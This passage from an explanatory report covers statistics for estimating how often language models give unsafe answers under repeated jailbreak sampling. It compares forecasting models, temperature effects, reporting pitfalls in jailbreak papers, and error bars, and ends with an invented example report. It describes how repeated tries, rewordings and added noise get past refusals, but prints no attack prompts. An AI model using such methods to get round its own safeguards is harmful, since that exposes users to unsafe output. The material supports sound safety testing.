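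*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* assumes that the per-prompt failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the at-least-once rate after $n$ samples, the forecast for a larger budget $N$ is

$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The share of prompts that have never failed therefore shrinks as a power of the number of samples. The tester estimates $\alpha$ from the number of failures on each prompt. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have failure probabilities close to zero, so the share that has failed at least once grows slowly. (The paper states the reverse at one point, but its formula gives this result.) If 60% of prompts have failed after 100 samples and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast is 84% after 1,000 samples and 94%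 after 10,000.

The paper tested this on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Each attempt could use a newly altered prompt, so the probabilities describe a request under a particular attack, not one fixed wording. Beta forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the accumulation formula. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, while the Beta forecast was 89.4% and the accumulation formula gave 77.2%.

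In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In his model, the logarithm of a prompt's average failure probability follows a bell curve, so the probabilities are approximately log-normal. (The model that did badly against Jones and colleagues' method also uses a bell curve, but it takes the logarithm twice.) A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely resistant prompts than a Beta distribution with the same typical values, so the exponent that corresponds to $\alpha$ keeps rising as the budget grows.

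Biroli tested this mainly on two Qwen models with 400 harmful requests, adding random noise to the model's internal representation of each prompt. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at a few hundred. When the exponent is 0.1, doubling the attempts produces a first failure in 7% of the prompts that had not yet failed, compared with 75% when it is 2. The Beta model also allows the exponent to change somewhat when there are few attempts, but it should then level off, and Biroli found no sign of that.

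He fitted both models on up to 100 noisy versions of each prompt and forecast the results for up to 10,000. His forecasts of the share of prompts that had never failed were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 for the Beta model. His model also did better on prompts he hadn't used for fitting and with a stricter judge. The result with the stricter judge matters because a human check found that only 14% of the outputs the main judge flagged from the smaller model were harmful, compared with 79% of those the stricter judge flagged.

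The difference between the two forecasting models has little practical effect when nearly every prompt has already failed. On the smaller Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. They differed only after the share of prompts without a failure fell below 0.1%, or less than one prompt in a set of 400. Either seems adequate for forecasting to ten times the tested budget. At a hundred times that budget, the log-normal model has better support, but the evidence comes from only two small language models in one family.

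Biroli's model also predicts failure rates at temperatures that he didn't use for fitting. It splits a prompt's resistance into a part that temperature doesn't affect, $a$, and a part that shrinks as the temperature rises. If $p_1$ is the failure probability of one noisy version of a prompt at a temperature of 1, its failure probability at a temperature $T$ is

$$p_T = e^{-a(1-1/T)}\,p_1^{1/T}$$

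With $p_1$ at 5% and $a$ at 1.8, about the average for the smaller Qwen model, the formula gives 1.5% at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.4% at 1.5. If temperature affected all of the resistance, the figures would be 0.25% and 13.6%. Biroli compared the two versions on 100 prompts at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5. The version with a fixed part had errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller.

This is the most direct evidence that a tester can predict failure rates at a new temperature, but it comes from one model with 3 billion parameters. The method also doesn't save work yet, because separating the two kinds of resistance took 100 noisy versions of each prompt and 300 responses to each version, or 3 million responses in total. A tester who can generate that many responses could measure the failure rate at the new temperature directly.

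### When the forecast stops applying

All of these tests checked forecasts against further lab samples, and none used failures recorded in a real product. Extrapolation is reasonable when the model and its settings stay the same, the new queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the forecast covers a range that the method has worked on before. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test set, so forecasting for billions of queries from a test set of 1,000 goes well beyond their evidence.

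Ordinary users can break the assumptions by wording a request differently. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get past refusals. For one request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest rewrite. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to other wordings of the same request.

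Testing many wordings of a request helps predict how often a model will fail. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of their rewritten requests to predict the worst failure probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both groups, so this doesn't test how well the method works on new subjects.

More samples can't make up for prompts that the test leaves out. Suppose a tester gets 3 million clean responses to prompts that represent 99.9% of real use. The upper bound on the failure rate for those prompts is one in a million. The other 0.1% is 1,000 queries in every million, and the test provides no evidence about them. If half of those queries fail, the overall failure rate is at least 500 in a million.

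Adaptive adversaries are a harder problem because they change the distribution of queries in response to the model. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it, so a query that was one in a million during testing may become common within a day. Biroli's model excludes attacks that build on earlier responses, and Jones and colleagues list adaptive users as an open question. For such attackers, a forecast based on random queries is closer to a lower limit on the risk than a prediction of it.

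Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast from live queries after launch. The updates would catch gradual changes in how people use a model, but they would probably be too slow for a new jailbreak, since the forecast can't include a wording until somebody has used it.

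## How should the results be reported?

A failure rate is only useful if readers know what the tester counted, how many responses each prompt got, and which settings and judge the tester used. Two tests that differ in these choices can give very different rates for the same model.

### Two misleading comparisons

The 2023 study that tested 49 settings reported success rates on Llama 2 13B chat of 0.89 for its own way of getting past refusals and 0.31 for a competing method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two rates measure different things. For its own method, the study sampled eight responses at each of the 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and judged only the one that a scoring model ranked highest. For the competing method, it judged a single response per prompt. The critics liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival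 on the old one.

The number of tries could explain the whole gap between 89% and 31%. If every prompt had the same failure probability, 0.56% per response would be enough to produce a rate of 89% over 392 responses. When Chouldechova and colleagues re-ran the study's method on the same model, only about 20% of single responses were unsafe, compared with 31% for the competing method. The competing method might therefore have scored higher with equal tries, although its 31% may come from different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted any success among 392 of the 500 versions of each prompt that the competing method went through.

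Nguyen and colleagues show that such choices can reverse a ranking. They tested two jailbreak methods, here called A and B, on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and then changed the number and arrangement of attempts:

| | Method A | Method B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses) | B leads by 32 points |
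| Revised test | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search, up to five responses) | A leads by 50 points |

With 50 requests, each lead has a margin of error of less than 20 points, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the reversal. But Nguyen and colleagues ran each test only once. They also warn that the revision changed both the number of responses and the number of separate searches in method B, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. The revised test still isn't quite equal, because method B makes extra calls to a model to rewrite its prompts. Neither ranking is the correct one, so a tester should state the budget and, if possible, show the results at several budgets.

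### What to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Their recommendations and those of Nguyen and colleagues overlap a lot. For a sweep, they come to roughly this list:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
| --- | --- |
| The unit: responses or prompts | 10% of responses and 10% of prompts are very different results |
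| The sample budget K and the stopping rule | More tries raise the at-least-once rate, and stopping early distorts the per-response rate |
| Every sampling setting, including top-p, top-k, seeds and length limit | Truncation can hide failures at any temperature |
| Model version, number format, system prompt, serving software and batch size | The same settings can give different text on different software |
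| The prompts, how the tester chose them, and the policy they test | Answering some "harmful" prompts breaks no policy |
| The judge's version, instructions, settings and measured error rates | Judges disagree, and their errors add up over many samples |
| The rate for unmodified prompts at the same budget | Repetition alone may explain the result |

Larsen provides a good example of how to report the technical settings. The paper lists the version of the serving software, the type of graphics card, the batch size of 32, the five seeds, the 512-token limit, the absence of a system prompt and each judge's temperature. A report should also include the number format, which Chouldechova and colleagues had to change because the original made the model unstable.

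The unit needs to be named carefully because researchers use the same name for different rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found two jailbreak studies that both report a "Top-1" rate. One appears to count a prompt as a success if any of about 50 attempts works. The other calculates a separate rate for each attack variant and reports the highest. If there are two variants and each works on a different half of the prompts, the "Top-1" rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second. Writing out "the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response in 50" avoids this ambiguity.

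Reports should also state what each average includes and how it is weighted. Nguyen and colleagues' average success rate under keyword matching is 68.3% across eight jailbreak methods, but 62.1% if it includes the unmodified requests. A test with 100 fraud prompts and ten self-harm prompts will also give different averages depending on whether each prompt or each category gets equal weight.

Comparing failure rates across categories is risky even when the averages are clear. If a model fails on 40% of the adult-content prompts and 10% of the hate-speech prompts, the gap may only mean that the adult-content prompts are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people who build test collections rarely try to match the difficulty of their categories. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of prompts come from real use, because it then measures how often each kind of failure occurs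 among the harmful requests people send.

Reports should give the judge's error rates separately for each model and, in a sweep, for each temperature. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the choice of judge changed which of two models looked safer. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. If a judge also guides the search for unsafe responses, a different judge should do the final scoring where possible, because the search may find harmless responses that the first judge wrongly scores as harmful.

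Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the baseline, the unmodified prompts, as many tries as the attack. If an attack gets five responses per request, the tester should send the plain request both once and five times. The results for individual requests then show which failures the attack added and which would have happened anyway.

A tester who forgets something on the list can often recover it from a detailed log. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier experiments weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. For a sweep, one line per response is enough if it records the prompt's identifier, the settings, the seed, the position in the sequence and each judge's label. Testers can publish these labels without the harmful text.

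### Estimating the at-least-once rate

A tester who has drawn 20 responses per prompt may want the at-least-once rate for 10, perhaps to compare it with someone else's result. Using only the first 10 responses wastes half the data. Putting each prompt's observed failure rate into the accumulation formula uses all the data but underestimates the rate on average.

There is an estimate without this bias. If $c$ of the $n$ responses to a prompt are unsafe, the estimated chance of at least one failure in $k$ responses is

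$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ responses, and the numerator is the number of ways to pick $k$ that are all safe. Subtracting the fraction from 1 therefore gives the share of picks that include at least one failure. The estimate for a whole test is the average of this share over the prompts.

If one of 20 responses is a failure, a random ten of them will include it half the time, so the estimated chance of at least one failure in ten responses is 50%. Putting the observed failure rate of 5% into the accumulation formula instead gives 40%.

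The 40% can look like the better answer, since it would be exactly right if the true failure probability were 5%. But the tester doesn't know the true probability, and one failure in 20 is only one of the results that it could produce. If the true probability is 5%, the possible results are:

| Failures in 20 responses | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate for 10 | Accumulation formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
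| 0 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 76% | 65% |
| 3 | 6% | 89% | 80% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 96% or more | 89% or more |
| Average | | 40% | 34% |

The unbiased estimate averages 40%, the true value. The accumulation formula averages 34% because its curve flattens as the failure rate rises, so overestimates of the failure rate raise the result less than underestimates lower it.

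*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the unbiased formula to a 2021 paper on models that write code, where it estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ programs works. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies the formula to jailbreaks and uses simulation to confirm that the accumulation formula is biased. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof that the first formula is unbiased. Any $k$ of the responses are a fair sample of size $k$, so checking them for a failure gives the right answer on average, and so does averaging the results over every possible choice of $k$ responses.

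The formula requires at least $k$ independent responses. When $k$ equals $n$, the estimate for each prompt can only be 0% or 100%, so it helps to have many more responses than $k$. When $k$ is larger than $n$, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* shows that no unbiased estimate exists, so the tester has to assume something about how failure probabilities vary between prompts.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested one such assumption, a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, on maths and science questions. Among other measures, they used ten answers per question to estimate the chance that all of 60 answers would be correct. If "correct" is replaced by "safe", this chance is one minus the at-least-once rate. The average error was 4.9 percentage points with the Beta mixture and 12.0 with the observed rates plugged in. Plugging in the observed rates also overestimated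 the chance on average, which in a safety test would make the model look safer than it is.

The direct formula was more accurate than the mixture whenever there were enough responses to use it. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the direct formula up to the number of responses drawn and the mixture beyond that. This seems right for safety tests too, as long as the report labels the mixture's estimates as forecasts.

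### Margins of error

A simple way to get a margin of error that allows for related responses is to resample whole prompts, a form of the method that statisticians call the bootstrap. For a test with 100 prompts:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100, allowing repeats. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses to each prompt drawn, and calculate the failure rate.
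3. Do this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% interval.

*evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing test results, does this for repeated responses to the same question. If a test contains several rewordings of each request, the tester should resample whole requests, because rewordings of the same request are also related.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes a quicker method for per-response rates, which is to average the responses to each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. The paper also shows that if failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, collecting two responses per prompt instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. In that case, no number of responses can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice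 of prompts.

These intervals describe what might happen with other prompts of the same kind. A company that only cares about a fixed list of requests can ignore the variation between prompts, and its interval will be narrower. The report should say which kind of interval it gives.

Standard formulas for intervals are unreliable in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on a bell curve when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, even if they allow for related questions. If 2 of 100 prompts fail, the bell-curve interval runs from −0.7%, an impossible failure rate, to 4.7%. The Wilson interval, a better method for simple proportions, runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. Larsen used it for the share of prompts that flip, which was 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B (interval 16.0% to 21.1%). Resampling also gives a misleading interval if no prompt fails, because every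 resample then has a failure rate of zero. In that case, the tester should use the 3/n bound, where n is the number of prompts.

Comparing two temperatures prompt by prompt is better than comparing their overall failure rates. Suppose a tester draws one response to each of 100 prompts at both temperatures, and 20 prompts fail at the lower temperature and 26 at the higher. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a difference of 6 percentage points with a margin of error of ±12, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if seven prompts went from safe to unsafe and only one went from unsafe to safe, the prompt-by-prompt comparison gives a margin of ±5, and the increase is probably real.

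### The worst of many settings

The highest failure rate observed in a sweep is usually above that setting's true rate, even with a perfect judge. Suppose 49 settings all have a true failure rate of 5%, and the tester sends 100 prompts once at each setting. By chance, the highest observed rate will average about 10%, and the lowest about 1%. A tester could easily report that failures "range from 1% to 10% depending on the setting" when the setting makes no difference.

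The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks as the number of responses per setting increases. It is also smaller when one setting really is much worse than the others, because luck then has less influence on which setting appears worst.

The remedy is to test the worst setting again with fresh samples and report only the new result. In this example, the retest will give 5% on average. The retest should use more responses than the original test, because the margin of error is about ±4 points with 100 responses and about ±1.4 points with 1,000 responses to different prompts. New prompts also rule out the possibility that the setting only looked bad on the original ones. The tester should still report how many settings they searched.

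Comparisons between settings have the same problem. The 49 settings form 1,176 pairs, and if all the settings are equally safe, about 59 of those pairs will look different at the usual 5% significance level. *evalci* corrects for every pair in the data, so a tester can't avoid the correction by reporting only the most striking pairs.

### One setting or all of them?

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report the whole range of results across settings. They studied settings of jailbreak methods rather than temperatures, but the question is the same for a sweep. They tested two families of jailbreaks on 100 prompts, one with 9 settings and the other with 36:

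| Jailbreak family and model | Highest rate at one setting | Average over all settings | Prompts that failed at any setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 settings, Mistral-7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| 9 settings, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| 36 settings, Mistral-7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| 36 settings, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| 36 settings, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

The highest rate can mislead readers in two ways. It is far above the average, so it doesn't describe a typical setting. It also leaves out many vulnerable prompts, because different prompts fail at different settings. A developer who fixed only the prompts that failed at the worst setting would leave between 18 and 33 of the 100 unprotected.

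Maple and colleagues propose two extra numbers. Union Coverage is the last column of the table. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the highest and average rates, divided by the highest rate. It is zero if every setting does equally well and approaches one if only a few work. In their example, one jailbreak has a highest rate of 80% and a measure of 0.8, while another has a highest rate of 50% and a measure of 0.2. The average rates are therefore 16% and 40%, so the second jailbreak does better on average despite its lower highest rate.

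They think the strongest objection is that an attacker will use the best setting, so the rate at that setting is the one that matters. They reply that an attacker can also try several settings, and the highest rate for a single setting doesn't show how often that would succeed. They answer the objection about cost by saying that researchers have usually already run many settings to choose one.

There is a strong case for publishing the rate at every setting, since this takes little effort and lets readers calculate any summary they want. The two proposed measures are less convincing. The sensitivity measure depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. In the 36-setting test on Llama-3.1-8B, 24 settings never produced a success. Leaving them out cuts the measure from 0.84 to 0.52, although the model and the threat are the same.

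Union Coverage combines the effect of varying the settings with the effect of trying many times. Each prompt got 36 tries, one at each setting, and Maple and colleagues don't compare this with 36 tries at the best setting. Judge errors could also inflate Union Coverage, since a judge with a 1% false-positive rate could wrongly flag about 30% of safe prompts at least once in 36 tries. The judge can't have made errors that often on every kind of output, because it flagged none of the 2,400 responses from the 24 settings that never succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B. The highest rates are probably a little too high because they were selected and measured on the same data, but this bias is small compared with the gaps in the table.

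A single number at the deployed setting describes what users get and is easy to compare between versions of a model. If the tester chooses the setting in advance, luck can't influence the choice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the result. In one of its examples, a model at a temperature of 1 has chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly that are spread evenly between one-third and 1, so it scores 67% on average. At a temperature of 0, it always gives its likelier answer and scores 75%.

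The better approach depends on who controls the temperature. If a chatbot's users can't change it, the report should lead with results at the deployed setting, show how the at-least-once rate grows with K, and treat other temperatures as background. If customers can choose the temperature, or anyone can download the model, no single setting represents how the model is used, so the main table should give the rate at every tested setting. An average over settings is meaningful only if it weights each one by how often people use it, so a plain average over a grid with many high temperatures doesn't reflect actual use.

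### A model report

The following report uses invented data. The tester sent 200 unmodified harmful requests to one version of a chatbot whose deployed temperature is 0.7. For each request, the tester sampled 50 responses at each of three temperatures, with no early stopping or truncation. Two people read every response the judge flagged, and the table includes only the failures they confirmed. The intervals come from resampling requests.

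| Temperature | Unsafe responses | Requests with at least one in 10 | Requests with at least one in 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% (0.5–4.0%) | 2.0% (0.5–4.0%) | 2.0% (0.5–4.0%) |
| 0.7 (deployed) | 1.7% (0.4–3.5%) | 4.4% (2.3–6.9%) | 10.0% (6.0–14.5%) |
| 1.0 | 1.9% (0.7–3.4%) | 6.8% (4.3–9.5%) | 18.0% (13.0–23.5%) |

The two people also read 300 randomly chosen responses that the judge had labeled safe and found nothing unsafe. Up to 1% of the responses labeled safe could still be unsafe, so the true per-response rates could be about a percentage point higher than the intervals show. A full report would add the software details and the judge's error rates at each temperature.

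A correct summary would be: "At the deployed temperature, 1.7% of responses to these harmful requests were unsafe, and 10% of the requests got at least one unsafe response in 50 tries." These three sentences are wrong:

- **"The chatbot gives unsafe responses to harmful requests 10% of the time."** The 10% counts requests that failed at least once in 50 tries. Only 1.7% of the responses were unsafe.
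- **"Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 makes a typical response almost twice as dangerous."** The at-least-once rate for 50 tries almost doubled, but the share of unsafe responses hardly changed.
- **"About 17 in every 1,000 replies to users will be unsafe."** The test contained only harmful requests, which may be a tiny share of what users send.

Some findings don't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one use of adversarial testing as an "existence proof", an example showing that a model can behave in a certain way. One verified failure is enough to disprove a claim that the model never gives a certain kind of help, even if nobody knows how many responses the tester read before finding it. The tester should record the exact prompt, settings and model version so that the developer can investigate, and should say whether the failure came from the original model or a copy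 with added noise. The example doesn't show how often the failure happens, so the tester shouldn't call it common or rare.
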